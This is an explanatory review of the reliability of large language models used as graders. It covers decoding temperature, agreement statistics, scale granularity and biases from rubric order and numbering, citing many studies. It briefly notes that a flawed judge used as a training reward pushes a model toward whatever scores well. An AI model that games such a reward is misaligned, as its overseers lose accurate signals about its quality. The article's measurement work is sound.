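# How reliable are scores from language models used as judges, with fixed labels, strict output formats and deterministic decoding?

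## How a language model produces a grade, and what would make the grade reliable

An LLM judge is a large language model that follows grading instructions to assess a piece of text, usually written by another language model. It returns a number on a scale, a category such as pass or fail, or a choice between two candidate answers. Developers began using LLM judges because human grading is slow and expensive, and because older automatic measures work poorly for open-ended writing. BLEU and ROUGE, the standard measures for translations and summaries, count the words and phrases that an output shares with a reference text, but a good explanation of inflation for a ten-year-old may share very few with any reference.

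Two papers from 2023 set the pattern that many judges still follow, with written criteria, a fixed scale and a marked place for the number, although the models they used are long out of date. In *G-EVAL*, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) prompted GPT-4 to grade news summaries on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The grades had an average rank correlation of 0.514 with human ratings, against 0.474 for the best earlier method in their comparison. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) built a set of 80 two-turn questions and collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on which of two answers was better. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the people 85% of the time, and the people agreed with one another 81% of the time.

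Judges are now used for much more than ranking chatbots. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) surveys their use in assessing helpfulness, safety and factual reliability, and in supplying feedback during training. Safety researchers use them heavily, including in work on emergent misalignment, where a model fine-tuned on narrow bad data starts to misbehave broadly. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), for example, uses GPT-4o to grade each reply from 0 to 100 for how well it respects human values. *FairJudge* (2026) describes judging as a practical method for preference-based alignment, which trains a model towards the answers a grader prefers.

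A flawed grade can do more harm as a training reward than as a benchmark score that misleads readers, because training pushes the model towards whatever scores well. Liu and colleagues recognized this risk early. Their judge gave summaries by GPT-3.5 higher average scores than summaries by freelance writers, even on the articles where human graders preferred the writers' summaries.

### One grading call from start to finish

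Suppose a developer wants a chatbot's answer graded from 1 to 5. A program assembles a prompt containing the user's question, the chatbot's answer, a rubric that explains what each number means, and an instruction about the form of the reply. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes the call to the judge as a function that takes the type of evaluation, the criteria, the item and an optional reference answer, and returns a result, an explanation and feedback. Pointwise evaluation grades one answer by itself, pairwise evaluation chooses the better of two, and the two types can contradict each other. For example, a judge may give one answer a 5 and another a 4, then prefer the second when it compares them directly.

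The model processes the prompt as tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary. A common word or a single digit is often one token. The network uses all the tokens so far to compute a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. This loop produces the judge's whole reply, including any explanation.

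At some point the next token has to be the grade. In the running example the judge then gives these probabilities to the five labels:

| Label | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

This is the label distribution. The example assumes that the five digits share all the probability, but in practice some of it may go to other tokens, such as the word "four", unless the software blocks them. A probability of 0.35 on the label 4 means that the token "4" is 35% likely to come next, not that the answer has a 35% chance of deserving a 4.

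Temperature is the setting that controls how the software picks from these probabilities. It divides every logit by a number T before the softmax, so that the probability of label i becomes

p_i(T) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

where z_i is the logit. At T = 1 the probabilities stay as they are. Lower values exaggerate the lead of the front-runner: in the example the label 4 rises from 35% at T = 1 to about 43% at T = 0.5 and about 80% at T = 0.1. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software treats the setting as a request for greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. The judge outputs 4.

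Greedy decoding makes the judge look much steadier. Two independent draws at T = 1 from the distribution above would give the same label only 28% of the time. With greedy decoding, two runs always match if the probabilities come out the same, which real servers do not guarantee. But greedy decoding does not change the distribution. The label 4 still has about a third of the probability, and 3 is close behind. If a harmless rewording of the rubric moved 0.03 of probability from 4 to 3, the output would change to 3.

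A parser, which is ordinary code, then finds the label in the reply. The MT-Bench prompt for grading a single answer asked for a short explanation and then a rating from 1 to 10 inside double square brackets, so that a simple search could find the number. G-Eval's prompt ended with a form that had a blank after the name of the criterion. In a test by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-3.5 returned an unusable format in 2.5% to 3.8% of comparisons, depending on the prompt, and GPT-4 in none. When a reply is unreadable, the pipeline has to retry, drop the item or fill in a default grade, and each choice can change the average score. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) therefore counts parse status and fallback behaviour as part of a judge's reliability. That seems right, since assigning a default grade of 1 when the judge's reply is unreadable is itself a grading decision.

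The program then stores the number 4, and would have stored the same number if the judge had put 96% on that label, so the judge's probabilities are lost. Liu and colleagues noticed two further signs of this loss: one digit tends to dominate, often the 3 on a five-point scale, and many answers tie because judges return whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals. They proposed recording the probability-weighted average of the labels instead, which would be 3.73 here.

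### Four properties that share the name "reliability"

Calling this judge reliable could mean that it will return 4 again tomorrow for the same prompt (repeatability), that it will still return 4 after an irrelevant change to the prompt (robustness), that other judges also return 4 (agreement between judges), or that the answer deserves a 4 under the rubric (validity). Setting the temperature to 0 directly affects only repeatability.

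Repeatability is the easiest of these to obtain, but a repeatable judge can still grade badly. A judge that always preferred the first answer, for example, would be perfectly repeatable. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small open models grade 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. LLaMA-3-8B gave exactly the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, yet its scores had a correlation of only 0.275 with the average of nine human graders. Disagreement among the human graders cannot explain this, because their ratings correlated at 0.967 on average. These were weak, old judges grading the output of GPT-2, so the low correlation doesn't show how current models would perform. Newer judges can also be repeatable but inaccurate, however. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judges at temperature 0 on pairwise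 comparisons and did repeated runs with 16 of them. The most repeatable of the 16, Qwen 3 8B, had a test–retest reliability of 0.992. It also had the strongest tendency of all 21 to favour an answer for its position in the prompt, and its chance-corrected agreement with the correct verdicts was only 0.289 on JudgeBench, a set of items with objectively correct verdicts.

Swapping the order of two answers tests a judge's robustness, since the order carries no information about quality. When Zheng and colleagues did this with pairs of very similar answers, GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in 65.0% of cases. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised this to 77.5%, but they warned that "high consistency may not imply high accuracy" and kept the plain prompt as their default. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, put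 stability under prompt variation before any comparison with people. This sequence makes sense because if the grades change with the prompt's wording, there is no single set of grades to compare.

Agreement between judges can be independent confirmation, but not when the judges share a mistake, as they will if the mistake is in the question. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a system of cooperating AI agents in which the researchers wanted to count false assertions. The judge's question covered any statement incompatible with the facts, so the judge also marked down agents that only reported a teammate's error. Labels from three capable judges reproduced the error when the researchers scored them in the original way. A better model would not have helped, because the judges were answering the question in the prompt.

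A valid grade stays the same when quality is unchanged and moves when quality changes. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested both requirements in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, using seven judges that assessed whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Some edits altered only the style, while others altered the claim, for example by turning a method that may help in one river basin into a method that helps in all basins. Human annotators decided which edits should change the verdict. At a matched level of stability, verdicts stayed the same under 94.5% of the irrelevant edits but changed under only 31.9% of the relevant ones. A test of stability alone could not have revealed this problem, because a judge that always gave the same verdict would pass it. Overclaiming is one narrow aspect of quality, and judges may well do better on others.

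### What the agreement statistics measure

Percent agreement, also called exact match, is the share of items on which two graders give the same label. It is easy to understand, but it can be high by chance when one label is much more common than the others. Suppose that 90% of a chatbot's replies are harmless, and a judge passes 90% of all replies at random, without reading them. On average, it will agree with a perfect grader on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of replies.

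Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Write p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement that chance would produce, given how often each grader uses each label. Then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Kappa is 0 for the random judge and 1 for a perfect one. A judge that agreed on 91% of those replies would have a kappa of 0.5. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) uses kappa to assess judges that grade replies to users who show signs of psychosis, because its researchers expected one label to dominate. Three judges reached 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56 against the human consensus.

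Kappa and percent agreement can differ widely on the same verdicts. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests judges on the tool calls of AI agents, found that pairs of judges with the ground truth agreed on 79.1% of verdicts on average, with a mean kappa of 0.419. Without the ground truth, they agreed on 92.6%, but kappa rose only to 0.559. *AgentJudgeBench* attributes the higher agreement to the prompt, which compressed the verdicts into fewer labels, rather than to real consensus.

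It also helps to check which items each figure includes. Norman and colleagues report that an 85% exact match on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48, and they attribute the gap to chance agreement of about one third. But 85% agreement with one-third chance agreement gives a kappa of 0.78. Ties are a likelier explanation for much of the gap, because the exact-match figure leaves out items that people called ties, while the three-label kappa appears to include them. In 2023, counting ties similarly lowered GPT-4's agreement with people from 85% to 66%.

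Basic kappa ignores the size of a disagreement, so a 4 against a 5 counts the same as a 1 against a 5, though weighted versions give partial credit for near misses. *Judging the Judges* (2024) objects that kappa calculates the agreement expected by chance from each grader's own label frequencies. That baseline therefore partly absorbs a judge's tendency to grade lower than people do, which is one of the things one wants to detect.

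Correlation answers a different question, namely whether two sets of grades rise and fall together. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the points lie to a straight line. Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, replaces the grades with their ranks and so measures only whether the order matches. Neither notices a constant error. Here is a judge that is always exactly one point too low:

| Answer | Human grade | Judge's grade |
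|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 3 |
| D | 5 | 4 |

Both correlations are 1, but percent agreement is 0 and kappa is −0.23, which is worse than chance. Such a constant offset is the simplest form of severity, which *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) defines as a systematic tendency to score low or high relative to a reference. A developer who only wants to know which of two chatbots is better can ignore the missing point if it is the same for both, but it matters to one who releases a model when its average grade reaches 4.

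Studies of judges often report correlation, which makes the judges look better than measures of agreement do. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found a median correlation of 0.69 between judges and experts across 13 studies, and advises reading correlation and agreement separately. In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), 36 of 54 judges reached a correlation of 0.80 with people, but only 27 of those 36 also passed a test of agreement based on kappa. Medical studies also rely on correlation. *A critical analysis of test-retest reliability in instrument validation studies* found that 18 of 29 studies with continuous scores used a correlation and never calculated the intraclass correlation, which is a better measure of test-retest reliability.

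The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the variance of interest divided by the total variance (Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen, 2019, *Intraclass correlation*). For grades, the variance of interest is the real spread in quality between answers. The total also includes unwanted variance from random error and, in the absolute-agreement ICC, from systematic differences between graders. The consistency ICC leaves those differences out. In the table, the estimated variance between answers is 1.67, the variance between the two graders' averages is 0.5, and there is no random error. The consistency ICC is therefore 1.67 / 1.67 = 1, and the absolute-agreement ICC is 1.67 / (1.67 + 0.5) = 0.77. Liljequist and colleagues recommend checking for a gap like this as a sign of systematic bias, and reporting both values when it appears.

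The judge's grades were all one point too low, yet its ICC of 0.77 counts as good on the common bands, which *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* takes from Koo and Li and which define good as between 0.75 and 0.9. The ICC is high because the four answers differ so much in quality that a one-point error is small by comparison. If people had graded the four answers 3, 3, 4 and 4, and the judge had still been one point too low each time, its absolute-agreement ICC would have been 0.40, which is poor on the same bands. An ICC therefore describes a judge on a particular set of answers and does not carry over to a set with a narrower range. It also depends on the formula used. Koo and Li (2016) count ten forms in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* and ask researchers to state which one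 they used.

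## Choosing how many points the scale has

Before writing a rubric, a developer has to decide how many grades the judge may give. The usual choices are pass or fail, 1 to 5, 1 to 10 and 0 to 100. More points can separate answers that a coarser scale lumps together, but each extra point adds a boundary that somebody has to define and the judge has to apply.

The loss from a coarse scale is easy to calculate in an ideal case. Suppose quality is spread evenly from worst to best, and a perfect grader sorts the answers into K equally wide bands. The correlation between the grades and true quality is then √(1 − 1/K²), and two answers picked at random get the same grade with probability 1/K.

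| Points | Boundaries to define | Correlation with true quality | Chance of a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.866 | 50% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.943 | 33% |
| 5 | 4 | 0.980 | 20% |
| 10 | 9 | 0.995 | 10% |
| 100 | 99 | above 0.999 | 1% |

Most of the gain from adding points to the scale comes from the first five. Points beyond that mainly break ties, which helps when picking the best of several good answers but matters much less when averaging hundreds of grades.

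A rubric can describe the difference between a 3 and a 4 on a five-point scale, but nobody can write one that separates a 73 from a 74 on a 0–100 scale. A pass/fail scale has only one boundary, but crossing it moves the score across the whole range. Neighbouring points on the 0–100 scale differ by only a hundredth of the range, so small variations in a judge's scores produce many mismatches, each of them minor. For this reason, *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) does not compare the size of exact-match effects between benchmarks with different numbers of labels.

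### Judges leave much of the scale unused

Real judges fall well short of the figures in the table because they give most answers one of a few scores. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini grade 2,284 of its own answers to benchmark questions from 0 to 5, and it gave the top score in 78.9% of cases. Two of those answers drawn at random would tie at least 62% of the time, compared with 20% for a five-point scale used evenly. Many of the top scores may have been correct, since the model can solve many of these questions, but they can't be used to rank the answers that share them. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that scores also bunched near the top on both 1–5 and 1–10 scales, so doubling the number of points did not solve the problem.

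An extreme case comes from *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), in which models graded Thai bar-exam essays in half-point steps. All 15 of Claude Haiku 4.5's scores in the cross-graded set were either 3.5 or 7.5, which amounted to pass or fail. Its written justifications were coherent legal analyses, so it had engaged with the essays.

On 100-point scales, grades crowd onto round numbers. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) collected 64,000 grades that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave to summaries, and found peaks at 60, 70, 80 and 90, with similar ones at 75, 85 and 95. In *CBEval* (2024), grades for 1,000 student essays clustered on multiples of 5, and 65 was the most common. These models are old, but *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) found that models also produce particular numbers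 more often when the prompt asks only for a random one, and that for some models those numbers change with the range. Part of a grade can therefore come from the numbers available on the scale rather than from the answer.

Kim and colleagues showed how much an awkward range can distort scores by having a judge score from 6.2 to 7.2. In 58.5% of cases the judge gave 7.0, which is only 80 when rescaled to 0–100. Telling the judge to give fully correct answers the maximum score reduced the share of rescaled scores more than 10 points away from the result on a 0–5 scale. On mathematics problems, that share fell from 64.8% to 3.2%. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult open-ended requests, it fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%, perhaps because "fully correct" is less clearly defined for such requests.

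Even ordinary scales can produce different average scores. GPT-5-mini gave the same Arena-Hard answers an average score equivalent to 97.4 out of 100 when it graded from 0 to 5, and 93.3 when it graded from 0 to 10 or from 0 to 100. But the order of eight competing systems stayed the same under all six ranges that Kim and colleagues tried for this comparison, so the shift matters mainly where a score has to reach a fixed threshold.

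Changing the number of points on the scale moves individual scores more than averages. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) had five recent models score texts for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity on scales with 3, 5, 11 and 21 points. Changing only the range moved a text's rescaled score by an average of 0.098 on a scale from 0 to 1, and put 18.2% of texts in a different third of the scale. Some of this is rounding, since a three-point scale has no value between 0.5 and 1. When the models could use decimals, the figures fell to 0.068 and 14.9%. The models also sampled their answers at ordinary temperatures, so some scores would have changed on a rerun with the same scale. Adding a detailed rubric made almost no difference.

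### Does a 0–5 scale agree best with people?

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of which scale brings model scores closest to human grades. Twelve graduate students and six models graded the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 32B and Mistral 7B. The items came from six benchmarks, with 25 from each: STS-B (how similar two sentences are), ToxiGen (toxic statements), MoralChoice (decisions in moral dilemmas), TruthfulQA (answers to questions that invite false beliefs), SummEval (news summaries) and MT-Bench. The students used the three scales in separate sessions, about a week or more apart.

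Li and colleagues then averaged the twelve people, averaged the six judges, and calculated the absolute-agreement ICC between the two averages:

| Items | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| STS-B | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| ToxiGen | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| MoralChoice | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| SummEval | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
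| MT-Bench | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

The 0–5 scale came first overall and on four of the six benchmarks. It also had the smallest average gap between people and judges, at 11.1% of the range, compared with 11.5% for 0–100 and 12.2% for 0–10. The 0–10 scale came last on five benchmarks but first on MT-Bench, the benchmark closest to grading a chatbot.

The overall ICCs are much higher than those for the open-ended tasks because pooling very different items raises the ICC. Despite its low ICC, MT-Bench had the smallest average gap of the six, at 8.5% of the range on the 0–5 scale. A narrow spread cannot fully explain the low ICCs on the open-ended tasks, though, because the people still told the answers apart. On the 0–5 scale, the human panel had an ICC of 0.899 on MT-Bench and 0.930 on SummEval, while the panel of model judges had 0.632 and 0.573. Twelve people have an advantage over six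 models, since averaging more graders gives a steadier result. But if these figures describe the panel averages, as they appear to, six of the same people would still have reached about 0.87 on SummEval.

SummEval also shows why agreement among judges is a poor basis for choosing a scale. Moving from a 0–5 scale to a 0–10 scale raised the judges' agreement with one another from 0.573 to 0.628 but lowered their agreement with people from 0.582 to 0.463.

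The paper's experiment compares numerical ranges. Graders could use fractions on every scale, so a judge could return 4.3 on the 0–5 scale. The experiment therefore does not test how many labels to give a judge that must choose from a fixed list of whole numbers. The paper's subtitle, which states that human–LLM alignment "is highest on 0-5 grading scale", goes further than the experiment can support.

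The differences are also small, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. A rough calculation for 150 items gives a 95% interval around 0.853 of about 0.80 to 0.89, which includes the results for both other scales. An interval for the difference between two scales would probably be narrower, because both were tested on the same items, but 0–5 leads 0–100 by only 0.013. With 25 items, the interval around the 0.570 for MT-Bench is much wider, roughly 0.24 to 0.78, so the win for 0–10 there could easily be due to chance.

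Temperature adds more noise to the comparison between scales. The main results used temperature 1, and Li and colleagues repeated the comparison for Llama and Gemini at four temperatures. The 0–5 scale did best in five of the eight comparisons and tied for best in one. Gemini's ICC on the 0–100 scale rose from 0.704 at temperature 0.7 to 0.784 at temperature 1, an increase six times as large as the gap between 0–5 and 0–100 in the main result. At temperature 0.1, the setting closest to greedy decoding, the 0–5 scale was ahead for both models, by 0.007 for Llama and 0.044 for Gemini.

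The human graders changed scales along with the judges, so they may account for some of the 0–10 scale's weakness. Agreement among the six men fell from 0.904 on the 0–5 scale to 0.836 on 0–10, while agreement among the six women barely changed. The judges' agreement with the men fell by 0.088, and with the women by 0.026. Twelve different students might well have produced a different ranking of the scales.

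A 0–5 scale is a sensible default, but these results give almost no reason to prefer it to 0–100. The choice of judge mattered far more. On the 0–5 scale, individual models ranged from 0.596 for Mistral to 0.816 for GPT-4o.

### The best range varies, but choosing it gains little

Other evidence also suggests that no single number of points is best for every task. For sentiment, Jo and colleagues found the lowest correlations with human ratings on three-point scales, at 0.87 to 0.90, while the best conditions reached 0.95. For political leaning, three points did best among the whole-number scales. The average F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, fell from 0.58 with 3 points to 0.48 with 21. But the reference labels were left, centre and right, which favours a three-point scale, and they described the news outlet rather than the sentence the model was scoring.

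*JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) tested score ranges of 1–3, 1–5, 1–7, 1–10 and 1–100 with small open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Across 30 combinations of dataset and model, each of the five ranges had the highest rank correlation with human grades at least once. This is weak evidence that the best range depends on the task. If all five ranges were equally good and luck decided each winner independently, every range would win at least once in 30 tries about 99% of the time.

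In a more informative test, Liu and colleagues chose the scoring method for 24 combinations on validation data, then measured it on held-out test data. The average correlation was 0.1865, compared with 0.1813 for always using 1–10 and 0.1486 for always using 1–5. The gain over 1–10 is tiny and has no confidence interval, and some of it may come from choosing between hard and soft scores. Weighting the combinations by their number of examples increased the gain to 0.067. Very large datasets dominate that average, so choosing a range may help mainly when there are many human grades to base the choice on.

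The fixed 1–10 scale also did better than 1–5 here, whereas Li and colleagues found the opposite. The results differ even on SummEval, where the best small judge here had a rank correlation with people of 0.566 on 1–10 and 0.469 on 1–5. The use of different measures may explain part of the difference, since scoring more harshly than people do lowers a judge's ICC but not its rank correlation.

JudgeMoE itself is a method for combining several judges that share a scale. It keeps each judge's whole label distribution, and a small trained network decides how much weight each judge should have on the item at hand. The pooled probability of label k is

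q_k ∝ exp( (1/T) Σ_j α_j log p_jk ),

where p_jk is judge j's probability for the label, α_j is that judge's weight, and T is a sharpening setting, here 0.7. The final score is the average label under the pooled distribution. Because the formula in effect multiplies probabilities, a label needs some support from every judge with substantial weight. Suppose two equally weighted judges give the label 4 probabilities of 0.60 and 0.01, and put the rest on 5. Ordinary averaging leaves the 4 with about 30%, but this method at T = 1 leaves it with 11%.

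One bad judge can therefore keep the pool from choosing the right label. On translations graded from 1 to 5, the six-judge pool had a correlation of 0.038, while the best single judge had 0.141. Keeping two judges and retraining raised the pool's correlation to 0.165. Over the ten original test conditions, JudgeMoE averaged 0.383, clearly better than the 0.304 for equal weights. The best single judge in each condition averaged 0.341, and JudgeMoE's lead over that could be chance. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.78, which limits how much any pooling can help.

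### Choosing a scale with a small set of human grades

Since no range wins reliably, the practical course is to compare two or three candidates on the actual task.

1. Start from the decision that the score will inform. Two labels are enough for blocking or releasing an answer, perhaps with a third that sends it to a person. For ranking systems, try 5 and 10 points. Drop any scale whose neighbouring labels nobody can tell apart in a sentence; adding up several yes-or-no criteria is another way to get a finer total.

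2. Collect 150 to 200 answers from the systems in question, including weak and borderline ones, and have at least two people grade them. Use the same human grades for every candidate scale, so that only the judge's side changes. They should be at least as fine as the finest candidate, or the coarse scales get the head start that three points had for political leaning.

3. Set half of the answers aside. Run the judge on the other half with each scale, using the model, format and temperature planned for real use. Run each scale twice to see how far scores move when nothing has changed.

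4. Count how often the judge uses each label. If one label takes most of the answers, say in the prompt what the top score requires and try again. A ten-point scale on which the judge uses three values is a three-point scale with a vaguer rubric.

5. Compare each scale with the human grades using a measure that fits the decision. For ranking, take the share of answer pairs that the judge puts in the right order, with half credit for ties. For a threshold, count wrong passes and wrong failures. Exact match would favour the coarsest scale.

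6. Estimate the uncertainty of the difference between two scales by resampling the answers with replacement a few thousand times, keeping each answer's scores on both scales together. If the middle 95% of the differences includes zero, take the scale with fewer points. A set this small can expose a bad scale, but it will rarely separate two good ones.

7. Check the chosen scale on the answers set aside, because the winner of several noisy comparisons tends to look better than it is. Then keep the scale fixed. If it has to change later, regrade the old answers before comparing averages or reusing a threshold.

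## Naming, ordering and numbering the labels

A five-point scale needs a name for each point, an order in the rubric, and a direction. Most judge prompts use the numerals 1 to 5, list them from worst to best, and use the highest number for the best answer. When a developer replaces 1 to 5 with E to A, or lists the same descriptions in reverse, judges give many answers a grade that isn't equivalent to the one they gave before. Their grades therefore depend partly on the symbols and layout, not only on the descriptions.

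### The same descriptions with other symbols and orders

Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured this with five judges at temperature 0. The judges graded about 5,400 responses from four benchmarks, writing detailed feedback before each grade. The standard rubric listed the scores from 1 to 5. Four variants kept every description but reversed the list, shuffled it, or replaced the numerals with letters (E to A) or Roman numerals (i to v). On BiGGen Bench, the largest of the four benchmarks, these shares of the grades changed, with the average shift in points in brackets:

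| Judge | Reversed list | Shuffled list | Letters | Roman numerals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24% (0.29) | 23% (0.27) | 18% (0.21) | 17% (0.19) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24% (0.29) | 31% (0.36) | 20% (0.23) | 20% (0.23) |
| Qwen3-32B | 29% (0.33) | 26% (0.30) | 25% (0.28) | 29% (0.33) |
| Mistral Small 24B | 31% (0.34) | 28% (0.31) | 25% (0.27) | 22% (0.23) |
| Qwen3-8B | 46% (0.53) | 35% (0.40) | 31% (0.35) | 33% (0.38) |

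GPT-4o changed 16% to 28% of its grades across the four benchmarks. The highest rate was 52%, for Qwen3-32B with Roman numerals on MT-Bench, where the average shift was 0.69 points. Most changes were to a neighbouring label. On BiGGen Bench, the grades that changed moved by an average of 1.1 to 1.2 points.

The changed grades sometimes agreed better with human scores. Two of the benchmarks have human scores, which gives ten combinations of judge and benchmark for each variant. Reversing the list raised the rank correlation with the human scores in eight of the ten, using letters did so in five, and shuffling the list and using Roman numerals did so in three each. Most of the changes in correlation were smaller than 0.03, and they have no confidence intervals. On the other two benchmarks, the reference scores came from GPT-4.1, and the correlation fell in 28 of 40 cases. However, GPT-4.1 had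 graded with an ordinary 1-to-5 rubric, so its scores may favour that layout.

The effect also depended on the judge. Roman numerals slightly raised GPT-4o's correlation on all four benchmarks, while Qwen3-8B did worse in 15 of its 16 tests. No symbol or order was best for every model.

GPT-4o's grades changed most when Li and colleagues added a reference answer worth 5 points to the prompt. The model changed 46% of its BiGGen Bench grades, and its agreement with people improved. A flip rate therefore measures how much a prompt change affects the grades, but not whether it improves them.

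The experiment also did not measure how often these five judges change their grades when the prompt stays the same, which can happen even at temperature 0. Some of GPT-4o's flip rate of 16% to 28% probably comes from this variation.

### Preferences for a place in the list

A rubric with five descriptions resembles a multiple-choice question, and language models often favour options in certain positions. This bias is hard to detect when the scores are listed in order from 1 to 5. If a judge often picks the fourth option, it may favour the fourth position or the numeral 4, or the answers may deserve a 4.

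Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, separated these explanations by grading every answer ten times, with the rubric in a different order each time. Five orders were rotations of the normal list (1-2-3-4-5, 2-3-4-5-1 and so on) and five were rotations of the reversed list, so each label appeared twice in each place. A judge that ignores position will therefore pick the label in each place 20% of the time, whatever scores the answers deserve.

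On news summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last option in the list 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B picked the first option 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. All the judges received the same prompts, so the direction of the preference depends on the model. This may be why reversing the list helped some judges and hurt others.

Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 had almost no effect on the preference, and neither did an instruction to ignore the order of the options. Writing the rubric as prose instead of a list made the preference 21% stronger, and adding a worked reference point at each end of the scale made it 34% weaker. For five of the six judges, the preference was weakest with three or five labels and stronger with two or nine.

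Xu and colleagues also ranked four answers to each prompt, once with scores averaged over the ten orders and once with scores from ten repeats of the normal order. The top-ranked answer differed between the two rankings on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and benchmark. Position preference is unlikely to be the whole cause, because GPT-OSS-120B had almost none and its top-ranked answer still differed on 21% to 38% of prompts. Ties may explain part of the difference, because repeating one order at temperature 0 mostly returns the same whole number, which leaves many answers tied. Averaging over different orders gives fractional scores that separate them.

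### Turning the scale upside down

Shuffling a rubric reorders the descriptions but keeps each one with its number. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* describes a harsher test that reverses the numbering, so that "5 = excellent" becomes "1 = excellent". The test covered seven judges and five benchmarks, again at temperature 0.

A grade s on the reversed scale must be converted before it can be compared with a normal grade. The converted grade is 6 − s on a scale from 1 to 5 and 11 − s on a scale from 1 to 10. On the 1-to-5 scale, a judge that rates an answer excellent should output 5 under the normal rubric and 1 under the reversed one, which converts to 5. If it outputs 5 under both, the reversed grade converts to 1, so the same answer is rated excellent under one rubric and very poor under the other.

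The share of answers with the same grade in both directions is the reversal agreement. A judge that varies from run to run will score badly on this measure even if the direction of the scale has no effect on it. The test therefore includes a second run with the normal rubric, which gives the repeat agreement, and subtracts:

deficit = repeat agreement − reversal agreement.

Four of the judges show why the subtraction matters. These are their results for the news summaries in SummEval:

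| Judge | Repeat agreement | Reversal agreement | Deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4 | 0.862 | 0.819 | 0.042 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.782 | 0.705 | 0.077 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.977 | 0.808 | 0.169 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 0.901 | 0.652 | 0.249 |

The deficit for gpt-5.4 is 0.042 rather than 0.043 because of rounding. On reversal agreement alone, Gemma-4-31B and gpt-5.4 look equally good. But gpt-5.4 changed about 14% of its grades when it ran the same prompt again, only slightly fewer than the 18% it changed after the reversal. Gemma-4-31B changed 2% of its grades on the rerun and 19% after the reversal. Its deficit is four times as large, and it drops from second place among the seven judges to sixth.

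The deficit was positive in 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and zero in the other. It was above 0.02, the paper's threshold for a difference of practical size, in 30 combinations. Larger models did not always have smaller deficits. Qwen3.5-122B had a larger deficit than Qwen3.5-27B on four of the five benchmarks.

Subtracting the repeat agreement corrects only approximately, because judges may repeat their grades less often on the unfamiliar reversed scale. In a separate check, gpt-4o-mini repeated 90.2% of its grades under the normal rubric and 86.6% under the reversed one. Using the average of the two as the baseline lowered its deficit from 25.2 to 23.4 percentage points, so most of the effect remained.

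The kind of criterion also seems to matter. On SummEval, six of the seven judges had their smallest deficit on consistency (whether the source article supports the summary's claims) and their largest on coherence or relevance. This may be because a judge depends less on the numbers when it has something definite to check. The evidence is mixed, though, since safety was among the most affected categories on BiGGen Bench even though its criteria are fairly explicit.

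A judge with a large deficit can still grade well on the usual scale. Of the seven judges, Gemma-4-31B had the highest rank correlation with human ratings on SummEval, at 0.394, despite its deficit of 0.169. Rubrics rarely use 1 for the best answer, and the practical risk is probably greatest for rubrics that reverse the usual direction, such as one that gives 5 to the most serious errors.

### When the numbers or the criterion change the meaning

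Renumbering a scale sometimes seems to change how a judge interprets its labels. Jo and colleagues also compared scales such as 1 to 5 with scales such as −2 to +2. Switching the numbering moved 20.3% of texts into a different third of the scale, though part of that figure is ordinary variation between runs.

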